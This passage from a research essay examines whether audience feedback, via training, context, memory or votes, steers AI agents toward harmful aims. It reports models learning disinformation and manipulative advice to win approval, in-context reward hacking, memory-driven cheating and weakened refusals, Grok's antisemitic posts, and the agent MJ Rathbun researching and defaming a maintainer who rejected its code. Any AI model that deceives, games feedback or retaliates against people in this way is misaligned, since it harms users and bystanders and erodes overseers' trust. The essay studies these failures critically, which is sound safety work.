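| | | Populism | 26.69% | 29.87% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
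| | | Populism | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98% | 1.37% |

### How much weight the figures can bear

Many of these harms are rare enough for chance to matter. Among 1,024 test items, the number of Qwen's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 13, a relative increase of 40 per cent that could easily be luck. The rise in disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much too large to be luck. El and Zou ran the judge three times and averaged the results, which makes the labels more reliable but doesn't show how much the outcome would vary if they trained the models again. Harm rose in nine of the ten rows, so a general upward tendency is plausible even though most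 of the individual increases are weak evidence.

The exception is Llama, which became more popular on social media while its disinformation there fell by 29 per cent. El and Zou found more exceptions with a second audience, for which they replaced the biographies with brief demographic profiles of age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The trained models gained about as much approval as before, or more. Populism and misrepresentation still rose, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. On social media, Qwen produced 77 per cent more disinformation with text feedback and 12 per cent less with rejection fine-tuning. A model can evidently win approval without becoming less accurate, and whether it does seems to depend on the audience, the model and the training method.

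The labels are also narrower than their names suggest. The judge counted a message as disinformation if it introduced a number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the toll as 80. This is an error, but not what most people would picture when they read that disinformation rose by 188.6 per cent. The judge would also flag a true figure from outside the source, and would miss a false claim that contained no number. For populism, it looked for charged phrases such as "the system is broken".

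People who checked a sample of the judge's labels agreed with 18 out of 20 for four of the harms and 16 out of 20 for unsafe encouragement. This suggests the judge mostly applied its definitions as a person would, so the definitions are a more serious source of doubt than the labelling.

### Evidence from real people

El and Zou showed human volunteers pairs of product descriptions, one by the original Llama model and one by the version trained with text feedback. The volunteers preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, very close to the 55.9 per cent among simulated buyers. This suggests the gains also hold with real people, at least for sales. The experiment didn't test whether training on real people's choices would produce the same harms. El and Zou point out that real users may know more than the simulated ones and penalise made-up claims.

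Meta has trained a model on the reactions of a real crowd at much larger scale. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that suggests new wording for advertisements. The researchers took past advertisements that differed only in their text, trained a reward model on which version Facebook users had clicked more often, and used that reward model to train the writing model. In a ten-week trial with almost 35,000 advertisers, those given the new model had a click rate of about 3.3 per cent, against 3.1 per cent for those given a model that had only learned to imitate good examples.

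Jiang and colleagues' study is the closest real-world counterpart to El and Zou's sales experiment, but it focused on clicks and how many versions advertisers created, not on whether the text was accurate. Advertisers also had to select each suggestion before it ran, which may have kept out some false claims. Meta could partly settle the question by comparing both models' suggestions with the advertisers' original text.

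Meta's chatbot experiment, in which Han and colleagues trained models on users' heart reactions, didn't measure deception either. The changes it recorded look more like changes in style. The models trained on hearts had a bubbly tone, said goodbye repeatedly and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may find it especially hard to tell good advice from pleasant advice.

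There is better evidence that real users sometimes reward harmful replies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because Claude endorsed what the user already believed. In some of these conversations, it confirmed elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution. The paper also reports that users gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual, and that a model trained on human preferences didn't reliably discourage such conversations. Gameable users like those Williams and colleagues simulated therefore seem to exist, although the study didn't train a model on their ratings.

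In a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, training on human judgements also led models to mislead paid evaluators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues, who cite the study, expect ordinary users to be easier to exploit, because a chatbot usually has some information about the user who will rate it and none about a hired evaluator.

Later experiments have found deception under related incentives, but none is a replication. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B agents became less honest when researchers trained them to get the best deal for themselves in bargaining. The researchers rewarded profit rather than approval. They never rewarded deception, and they penalised the agents for moving too far from the original model.

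*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a smaller effect in a second model, whose deception rate began at 21 per cent. Training for the business's interests raised the rate to between 23 and 25 per cent, while training for honesty lowered it to 17 or 18. The authors call this "directional evidence rather than a confirmed replication". All of these models are small by current standards. A more capable model might resist such training better or get better at spotting which users it can exploit.

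### An aim or only a style

El and Zou's results give little reason to think that their models acquired an aim. El and Zou tested the models on new products, candidates and articles, but always on the task the models had trained for. Most of their examples are changes in wording, such as a campaign speech that began to attack "the radical progressive left". They also note that the simulated audience may have preferred text in a style like its own.

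The evidence from Williams and colleagues is stronger. Their therapy model encouraged one user's drug use but gave sound advice to another who differed only in a few character traits, whereas a style of speaking would probably show up with everyone. Some behaviour also carried over to new situations. A model trained only in the advice setting consistently lied about bookings when the researchers moved it to the booking setting, where nobody had rewarded it for lying. Both results fit an aim of winning approval, but they also fit a set of trained habits, such as hiding bad news and encouraging anyone whose profile contains a certain cue.

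In the filtering experiment, the model turned to discouraging customers over many rounds of training, once lying no longer worked. This can look like the model choosing a new means to its goal, but nobody showed that a finished model would change tactics by itself when its usual one failed.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied. In one case, a restaurant owner who had stopped using methamphetamine three days earlier asked whether to take a small dose to get through the week. The model wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", and then told him to take it. More often, the model wrote that the harmful advice was good for the user. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this reasoning, because the instructions had pressed the model hard to explain its motives and such explanations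 may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply.

Dragan, who also worked on the Williams experiment, argues that the largest risks come when models can pursue a goal coherently in situations unlike their training. Researchers could test for this by giving the trained therapy model a user whose profile marks them as gameable, but who explains at the start that they will give a thumbs-down to flattery and a thumbs-up to hard truths. A model that had only learned to respond to the profile would keep encouraging the user's worst ideas, while one that sought approval would start giving honest advice.

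## How an audience changes an agent without retraining it

A language model's output depends on both its training and its context, which is the text it reads before it writes. An audience can therefore change how an agent behaves while its weights stay fixed. When the context contains the agent's earlier posts and the reactions to them, the model can often work out which posts were well received and write more like them. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), this is usually called in-context reinforcement learning.

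In 2024, Pan and colleagues described a harmful form of the process, which they called in-context reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose, as Cursor's coding agent learned to do in training. In-context reward hacking can happen without retraining if a model can read its own results and try again.

### Posts that get harsher with each revision

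Pan and colleagues' best-known example is an agent tasked with increasing engagement on social media. After readers react to a post, the agent reads its earlier posts, sees how they did, and revises them to attract more attention. If a sharper post did better last time, the agent makes the next one sharper still. In their experiment, posts became more toxic when a model revised them for engagement, although toxicity was never the goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, treats this kind of escalation as a typical failure of agents that process their own earlier output.

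The agent in this example got its aim, engagement, from its instructions, and the readers influenced only how it pursued that aim. A crowd can give an agent a lasting aim only if the crowd's reactions change something that the agent still uses in later sessions.

Even a weak correlation between harshness and upvotes can make the posts an agent keeps as examples harsher than its posts overall. Suppose an agent writes ten posts in a session and keeps the three with the most upvotes as examples for the next session. The posts vary in harshness with a standard deviation of 1, and harshness has a correlation of 0.2 with upvotes. The top three of ten posts average about 1.07 standard deviations above the mean in upvotes, so they will be about 0.2 × 1.07 = 0.21 standard deviations harsher than the ten as a whole.

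If the next session starts from those three posts and the same thing happens again, the average post after 20 sessions is more than 4 standard deviations harsher than at the start. Hardly any of the original posts would have been that harsh. But the model's weights and instructions are the same in every session, and they pull the agent back towards its usual manner. If s is the shift in each session and h is the share of the total shift that survives to the next one, the drift eventually levels off at

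s × h / (1 − h)

When half of the shift survives, the drift levels off at about 0.2 standard deviations, which nobody would notice. With the same weak taste for harshness among readers, it levels off at about 4 when 95 per cent survives. The model assumes that this taste and the spread of the posts stay the same, but a real audience might get tired of harsh posts long before the drift levels off.

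Newer models are still susceptible to this influence. *COBALT* (2026) tested them in programming, where a model writes code, sees which tests the code fails, and revises it. When the researchers made some of the tests wrong, even the latest models often changed their code to fit the wrong tests, and extra training on examples of faulty feedback only partly fixed the problem. A wrong test is like a crowd that applauds the wrong thing, except that a programmer can correct the test.

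### What memory carries forward

An agent with stored memory keeps more of each shift in its behavior, and developers have good reasons to give agents memory. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, who work for The Memory Company, used the company's memory system to measure how much an agent can learn from feedback while its weights stay fixed. Their agent handled 97 simulated banking requests, four times each, and had to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents. After each conversation, it learned only whether it had succeeded. It then wrote itself a rule about what to do or avoid in that kind of situation, and it could search these rules later.

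This single bit of feedback raised the agent's success rate to 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory. When the agent also saw the correct actions after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times. With a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised success from 25 to 40 per cent. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries about as much information as the single bit, so it could also change what an agent does within a few conversations.

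The feedback in this experiment was always right, because a program compared the final state of the bank's database with the correct one. Users' clicks are not guaranteed to be right, so an agent that learned from them by the same method could learn whatever they happen to reward. The lessons also worked for other models. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it could read the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had written, and Claude's rose by 7 points with Mistral's rules. So if several agents share a memory, a habit that one audience taught could spread to agents that never met that audience.

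Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how agents behave when the feedback they remember rewards the wrong thing. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave an agent a record of past actions, the feedback on them, and a new request. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business. One customer service agent offered refunds nobody had requested. A medical agent, whose memory linked reassurance with success, told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing.

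Shao and colleagues wrote the histories themselves to bring out the problem, so the 60 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. But they saw similar results when the agent built its memory by talking to simulated users. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the experiment with 11 recent models and again found much more unsafe behaviour once the agents had memories. Adding a precaution to the agents' instructions generally helped a little.

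In the gunshot case, the agent applied a remembered lesson to a situation where it did obvious harm. The case is weaker evidence that the agent had an aim, because an agent that wanted good ratings would presumably see that a wounded person needs an ambulance and would rate any other advice poorly. The agent seems to have copied a successful action without considering why it had succeeded.

Memory can also lead an agent to keep repeating something it discovered by chance. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, with memory of their earlier games and the solution hidden where they could find it by cheating. Two models never cheated. The other three often played several games before they found the solution, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again.

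The remembered lessons needn't concern harm. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent solve ordinary programming problems for three rounds and write down what it learned. Before this, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. With its notes in its context, it refused 54.4 per cent, though no audience had rewarded it for complying. In the simple model above, the developer's safety training helps pull an agent back to its usual behaviour. This result suggests that a growing memory can weaken that pull by itself.

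Lessons in an instruction file may last longer still, since the agent rereads it every session. OpenClaw keeps such files as plain text on the operator's computer. *ASTELD* (2026) warns that an attacker could permanently change the agent's behaviour by altering these files, for example through a malicious add-on or instructions hidden in text the agent reads. A crowd can change them without breaking in, because the agent can edit the files itself.

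### Grok and the tone of the thread

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July that accidentally restored some old instructions. They were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok's replies.

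xAI experimented with the instructions to find the ones responsible, and identified three. The first told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in its answer. The third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

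The feedback channel in this case was the thread. Grok could take its tone from the earlier posts without needing like counts. A hateful reply then became part of the thread, where it could influence the next one. This loop is much faster than those that run through training or memory, but its effects are less likely to carry over from one thread to another.

Most of the evidence suggests that Grok was echoing its users. After xAI removed the old instructions, some users demanded the return of MechaHitler, and Grok's account replied that MechaHitler had been a bug. The behaviour had stopped even though the hostile crowd was still there, which shows that the crowd couldn't sustain it without the instructions. A test for persistence would do the reverse, keeping the instructions and removing the hostile posts. There is no sign that the crowd's posts had changed Grok in a lasting way.

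Engadget reported that some of Grok's Nazi references came without any prompting from users, which doesn't fit the idea that Grok was only echoing the people it was talking to. If those threads were harmless, the behaviour had spread to conversations where nobody had supplied a hateful tone. The influence of other users could explain this, but the instruction to be blunt and offensive could explain it equally well, and so could something in the model's training. Nobody reported that Grok looked for another way to spread hatred when one way failed. The closest thing it had to an aim was to engage the user, and that came from xAI's instructions.

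xAI ran these tests itself, and it had an obvious interest in blaming a few lines of text and not the model. Musk gave a slightly different explanation at the time. He said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put more of the weight on people who were manipulating it. The two accounts are compatible, since an instruction to match users' tone makes manipulation easy. But the more the episode depended on people who were deliberately provoking Grok, the less it counts as crowd steering.

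### MJ Rathbun's instruction file

A better candidate for a lasting change is MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent that an anonymous operator set up to find and fix bugs in scientific software. In February 2026, it proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the proposal because the project requires the involvement of a human who understands each change.

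The agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions and looked online for personal information about him. It then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, and presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh writes on his blog, The Shamblog, that a second post listed what the agent had learned, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". An agent that reread such a list at the start of each session might well treat the next rejection as another fight, though nobody has shown that MJ Rathbun did so.

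The operator came forward later that month and published the agent's character file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "You're important", "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The rule labeled as the only real one was not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, because people who want a model to misbehave usually need elaborate tricks to get around its safety training.

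The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared, and said they sent the agent only messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* points out that the operator has not explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

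The operator didn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had been added to the file or changed. Early on, the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, and the operator guessed that this had changed the file. If so, an audience altered the agent's lasting instructions, and the agent then did harm on another site where that audience was absent. This would resemble the planning agent's case, except that the accounts on Moltbook belong to agents, some of them closely controlled by humans.

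There is some evidence that the agent edited its own character file. OpenClaw's standard template invites the agent to update the file, and Shambaugh notes on The Shamblog that many of the lines match the style of AI writing. But others sound human and contain human mistakes, including "Your a scientific programming God!" The file also included an instruction to inform the user of any change. Shambaugh counts this as evidence that the operator wrote the file much as published. An operator who was at fault would also have a reason to blame the agent's own edits. Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the operator wrote several combative lines and the agent added or changed others.

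Even if the agent did edit the file, Moltbook may not have prompted the edits. The agent also read comments on GitHub, where programmers share code, and wrote regular blog posts reflecting on its own work. The file could have changed gradually without any audience influencing it. The operator also kept switching between models from different companies, so the agent's manner might have changed without any edit. A dated history of the file would resolve much of this uncertainty, but the operator hasn't published one. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* overstates Shambaugh's claim when it cites him for "documented cases of personality drift".

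The operator may also have ordered the attack, or a person may have written it while pretending to be an agent. Someone created a cryptocurrency token named after the agent within an hour or two of the story spreading, so there was money to be made from the attention, although Shambaugh suspects outsiders created it. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and The Shamblog places the attack eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that software rather than a person was running the account, but it doesn't rule out an order from the operator or show where the lines in the file came from.

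Of the three cases, MJ Rathbun comes closest to passing the test for choice of means. When the ordinary way of contributing code failed, the agent researched Shambaugh, who had blocked it, and then applied public pressure. But it was probably pursuing an aim its operator had given it, which was to get its code accepted. Hurting Shambaugh looks like a means to that aim or a response to the combative lines in the file.

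The evidence that the behaviour persisted is weaker. The agent published an apology and attacked nobody else, though it went on proposing code changes to other projects. It is disputed whether the combative lines came from Moltbook or from the operator. If they came from Moltbook, the agent applied a lesson from there to a new situation on GitHub, but if the operator wrote them, it was following instructions. The case shows that a few mild sentences in a file can lead an agent to do harm that its operator says was unintended, but it doesn't show that a crowd put them there.

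The public reaction could also have steered the agent. About a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute took the agent's side, according to Shambaugh. If the agent had recorded only those comments, it would have had plenty of encouragement to do the same thing again.

### Truth Terminal's money

Truth Terminal is an experimental agent that posts on X, and its audience gave it money as well as attention. In October 2024, some people called it the first AI millionaire. *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, the Collective Intelligence Project's interview with the agent's maker, lets readers separate most of what he contributed from what the audience contributed.

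Andy Ayrey made Truth Terminal by further training Llama 70B, a public model from Meta, on about 500 megabytes of conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus. He says this was enough for the model to absorb his way of seeing the world. The model got its interests from him, and much of what it posted was about "memetic fitness", the ability of an idea to spread from person to person. Ayrey also supplied much of the judgement about what to post. He describes having the model produce alternative continuations, choosing among them, and steering towards those that seemed new.

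Traders later created a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, in response to Truth Terminal's posts and promoted it widely. The price rose until the tokens allocated to the agent were worth more than a million dollars. The traders gave the agent resources and fame for a theme it had before they arrived.

Money works as feedback only if the agent or someone who influences the agent responds to it. A donation or a rise in the token's price could change the agent if the agent read about it, kept a note and wrote more of what had brought the money in. Money could also change the agent through Ayrey, if he saw which posts excited the traders and began to select more like them. Ayrey says the agent's humour had already persuaded him to act on its behalf. An audience that won over the operator could therefore steer the agent without giving it any feedback directly. The interview doesn't establish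 that this happened.

This case also shows a weakness in the test for persistence. Truth Terminal's interest in spreading ideas would very likely survive if every follower left, because it never depended on them. An aim's survival is evidence of crowd steering only if the aim was absent or weaker before the crowd arrived. The same condition applies when an aim appears in new situations, because an aim that came from Ayrey's training would appear there too. An agent whose operator selects its posts also has little opportunity to show how it would choose means. The traders' money is better evidence of how much an agent could do with a crowd's support than of where its aims come from.

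### Votes on Moltbook

A single case has too many possible explanations, so it helps to study many agents at once. Feng and colleagues collected more than a million posts and three million comments that 148,000 agents wrote on Moltbook during the site's first month, in early 2026. They used this dataset, MoltNet, to measure how agents behaved before and after their most upvoted post.

Feng and colleagues calculated the share of each agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. The average was about 60 per cent among the most popular agents, but about 35 per cent among agents of middling popularity. Only the more popular agents, then, tended to post more after their most upvoted post than before it, and the rest tended to post less. Even among the popular agents, the extra posting may have caused the popularity, because popularity was measured by total votes and an agent that keeps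 posting has more chances to collect them.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether agents moved away from their stated characters. They used a language model to turn texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and compared each agent's posts with its description of itself. They did this for the 9,214 agents that had a long enough description and at least three posts. The average similarity fell from 0.345 before an agent's most upvoted post to 0.256 after it, and 71 per cent of the agents became less like their descriptions. The drift was more common among agents whose most upvoted post had a very high score.

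These descriptions are a poor guide to what the agents were like at the start, because most agents hardly wrote in character even then. Feng and colleagues also paired descriptions with posts and comments at random, and found the level of similarity that only 5 per cent of these random pairs exceeded. Just 5.8 per cent of the agents' real posts exceeded that level when paired with their own agent's description.

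Upvotes may not have caused the fall in similarity either, because agents became less like their descriptions over time anyway. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity of all posts and comments, regardless of votes, fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. Comparing an agent's history before and after its most popular post will pick up some of this general decline.

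A flood of near-identical posts could also have produced much of the effect. Commands for trading a token called mbc-20 made up 57 per cent of the posts in the data, and about 356,000 of them appeared on 9 February. If an agent described itself as a poet, had a popular post in its first week and then started posting these commands, its similarity score would fall sharply regardless of any effect from upvotes. Feng and colleagues' criteria for including an agent in this comparison didn't exclude such posts.

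What the design lacks is a comparison that keeps everything the same except the votes. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, came closer to one, also with data from Moltbook. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks, of ten posts for example, and picked out the top and bottom 30 per cent of each block by score. If votes guide an agent, its next block should be closer in meaning to the successful posts and further from the unsuccessful ones. They combined the two movements into one number:

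net progress = increase in distance from low-scoring posts − increase in distance from high-scoring posts

To find out how much progress would appear by chance, the researchers shuffled the scores within each block and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results were almost identical, and both centred on zero. Comparing wording instead of meaning gave the same result. In a separate test, agents' later posts moved no closer to posts they had commented on than to random posts from the same day.

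Li and colleagues' method tests crowd steering better because it measures whether agents moved towards what the voters liked, whereas Feng and colleagues measured only whether agents moved away from where they had started. Both findings can be true if agents change for reasons unrelated to votes. In the simple model above, h would be close to zero for a typical Moltbook agent, so almost nothing the voters rewarded would carry over into its next posts.

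Agents on Moltbook do show some influence on each other within a single thread. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7 per cent of comments below posts hostile towards another agent were also hostile, against 3.6 per cent below other posts. This resembles what xAI described in Grok, but some subjects may simply provoke hostility in everyone who discusses them. Most hostile comments received no reply.

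Li and colleagues' result doesn't rule out steering in a minority of agents. If one agent in a thousand recorded the votes on its posts and adapted to them, the overall distribution would look the same. Their measure also captures what a post is about better than how cruel it is. And because it compares each block of posts with the next, it could miss a slow change in character.

Neither study could establish whether an agent had read its scores, what its files contained, or whether its operator had changed the model. People could also post through their agents' accounts, so the agents may not have written some of the posts. An experiment could avoid these problems by starting many identical agents with the same files, randomly choosing which agents get upvotes for harsh posts and which for mild ones, and saving every version of the files. Any difference between the groups would then come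 from the votes or from chance.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* offers a likely reason why votes have so little effect on most agents. Drawing on earlier research, it describes Moltbook agents as "resistant to environmental change but highly sensitive to file-level edits". So votes probably have a lasting effect only if the agent writes them down, as the planning agent did. Many agents may never look up their scores.

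## Whether anyone in the crowd intends the harm

The second premise is that an agent can acquire a harmful aim that nobody who gave it feedback intended. Intending something is more than approving of it. A resident who upvotes a joke about the planning clerk wants to see the joke, and perhaps more like it, but may never have imagined that the agent would write to the clerk's employer. The premise therefore allows for thoughtless and even unkind feedback. It fails in a particular case only if a participant set out to give the agent the harmful aim.

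### Three readers and three steps

Suppose an agent runs a news page and has a persistent critic. It could publish the critic's name, publish the employer's name, and urge readers to complain. Three readers react to each idea separately, and the agent does whatever most of them approve.

| | Publish the name | Publish the employer | Urge complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
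| Cal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | 2–1 for | 2–1 for | 2–1 for |

Each reader has a respectable reason for their position. Ada thinks people should know who is speaking and who pays them, but she dislikes pile-ons. Ben thinks the employer ought to hear from readers but would keep the critic anonymous. Cal thinks anyone who criticises in public can expect complaints but would leave the critic's employer out of it. Each step has the support of two of the three readers, so the agent names the critic, names the employer and sends its readers after both, although none of the three approved of that combination.

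List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three workers whose votes have this pattern. The workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense if and only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each condition wins by two votes to one, yet all three workers reject the sacrifice because each thinks that one condition fails. The group must either make a sacrifice that nobody supports or contradict its own votes on the conditions.

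List and Pettit then proved that other voting rules have the same problem. When questions are logically linked, as "A", "B" and "both A and B" are, no rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgements, counts everyone equally, and settles each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. A committee can avoid this by voting again on the whole plan. In the example, the plan would have lost by three votes to none, but an agent that counts reactions to separate posts never takes a vote on the whole plan.

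Elections can produce the same pattern. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that the winning combination of answers can be the one that the fewest people voted for. It reports a real case from November 1990, when voters in Los Angeles County decided on 28 propositions and none of about 1.8 million ballots matched the winning combination. This is less surprising given that 28 yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations.

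Their more telling example is a vote on three environmental bond measures. The first and third passed and the second failed, although fewer than 6 per cent of voters had chosen that combination and about half had voted yes to all three or no to all three. People who didn't choose the winning combination may still be content with it, so the ballots don't show that anyone objected to the outcome.

The outcome can be worse when people's opinion of one step depends on which others are taken. If Ada, Ben and Cal all rank the full set of steps below every other combination, including doing nothing, then voting on each step separately gives them the outcome all three like least. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that majority voting can have this result, and that voting on the issues one after another prevents it. Once the name and the employer were public, all three readers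 would vote against urging complaints.

An agent's audience often lacks this protection. People who see its third post may not have seen the first two, and may not know that the critic's name and workplace are already public.

Taking three steps once doesn't mean the agent has an aim. But if the agent writes down that each step was well received, and rereads the note at the start of every session, it will treat the next critic the same way, under a policy that nobody approved.

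### What a single score leaves out

Reward models have a related problem even when raters judge whole answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income, a lapse of attention, or the criterion a developer told the rater to apply. They proved that standard training combines preferences across these differences by Borda count, just as it does when raters simply disagree. An answer's Borda count is, in effect, the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

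This count measures how many people prefer an answer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, so poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

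An invented example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose that 80 per cent of students are well off and lose 1 point of benefit when a reply mentions the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 50 points. On average, mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 points. But four out of five comparisons go against it, so the reward model scores it lower by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. If half of the starting model's replies mention the grant, training with β at 1 cuts that share to 20 per cent. With a weaker penalty, β at 0.5, the share falls to about 6 per cent. The well-off students truthfully reported that the information was no use to them, and never meant to keep anyone out of college.

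Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar effect in real training data. They trained reward models on a public dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful of two replies and others the less harmful. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. The reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful reply higher than the safe one for about 4 per cent of the prompts. The figure was 52 per cent for the model trained only on the helpfulness judgements and 25 per cent for the one trained on both.

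No rater had to favour harm to produce that last figure. Many raters were judging helpfulness, and a reply that goes along with a harmful request is usually more helpful, in a narrow sense, than a refusal. Of all the evidence on combined signals, this comes closest to demonstrating the second premise with real people's judgements, although it concerns a reward model's scores and not an agent's behaviour.

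As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to estimate a spread of scores for each answer. The spread is wide when raters with different criteria disagree. When they judged each answer by the low end of its spread, the best version rated the harmful reply higher for only 13 per cent of the prompts. Its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness was 66 per cent, against 68 per cent for the standard model.

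Giving more weight to strong feelings has its own dangers, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something terrible. It also can't be done reliably by asking people only which answer they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always identify the answer with the higher average benefit from such comparisons.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far the average benefit from a trained model can fall below the best average that any model equally close to the starting one could achieve. For standard training, the worst-case ratio of the best average to the trained model's average can grow exponentially with how sharply people's choices reflect differences in benefit. An alternative method, which looks for a mix of answers that no rival would beat on average, keeps the worst-case ratio about as small as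 possible. These bounds describe the least favourable populations, so they are a poor guide to typical ones.

Training on majority labels also hides disagreement among raters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that this made models overconfident about posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive, where confidence was least justified. The study covered one dataset with three raters per post, so a split vote might mean only that one rater misread the post. The idea that reward models have the same problem is still a hypothesis.

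### Who bothers to give feedback

Most users never rate anything, so the raters may differ a good deal from the people the agent serves. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that users of Meta's public chatbot gave a thumbs-up to 3 or 4 per cent of its messages and a thumbs-down to about 3 per cent. Users of Meta's later chatbot gave hearts even less often. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) explains that BlenderBot's users were also a selected group, adults in the United States who had accepted terms that allowed the release of their conversations for research.

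A small minority can supply most of the ratings if its members rate posts more often than everyone else. Suppose that 10 per cent of an audience enjoy cruel posts and rate one in five of those they see, while the other 90 per cent dislike them and rate one in a hundred. For every thousand people who see a cruel post, 20 approve and 9 object, so the agent records 69 per cent approval.

Objections can also go unrecorded because people rarely downvote. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 6.7 million comments from Moltbook and found that 97.3 per cent had no upvotes and only 1,084 comments had a downvote. An agent that learned from these votes would get almost no sign that anything it wrote was unwelcome.

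The choice of paid raters also matters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that less consistent raters were also more lenient about harm. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and took their majority verdict on whether each prompt was harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

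In the example of the cruel posts, a tenth of the audience wanted cruelty, but enjoying a cruel post is different from trying to make an agent cruel. The people who stayed silent also contributed to the result, though they didn't want it.

### Culprits behind apparent crowds

The most serious objection to the second premise is that investigators of real incidents often find a few people in the apparent crowd who knew what they were doing.

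The classic example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft gave it the manner of a 19-year-old American girl and designed it to learn from the people who talked to it. Some of them sent it inflammatory slogans, and Tay soon began posting racist and sexist messages of its own. Microsoft suspended it after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

Many of the offensive tweets came from users telling Tay to repeat their words. This doesn't explain all of them, since Tay also answered "It was made up" when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". If that is right, the attackers weren't a crowd in the relevant sense, because they shared a plan. Microsoft had a motive to say this, since an attack sounds better than a product that let strangers teach it what to say. But the attackers' purpose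 was fairly obvious, since few people send slogans like those to a chatbot by accident.

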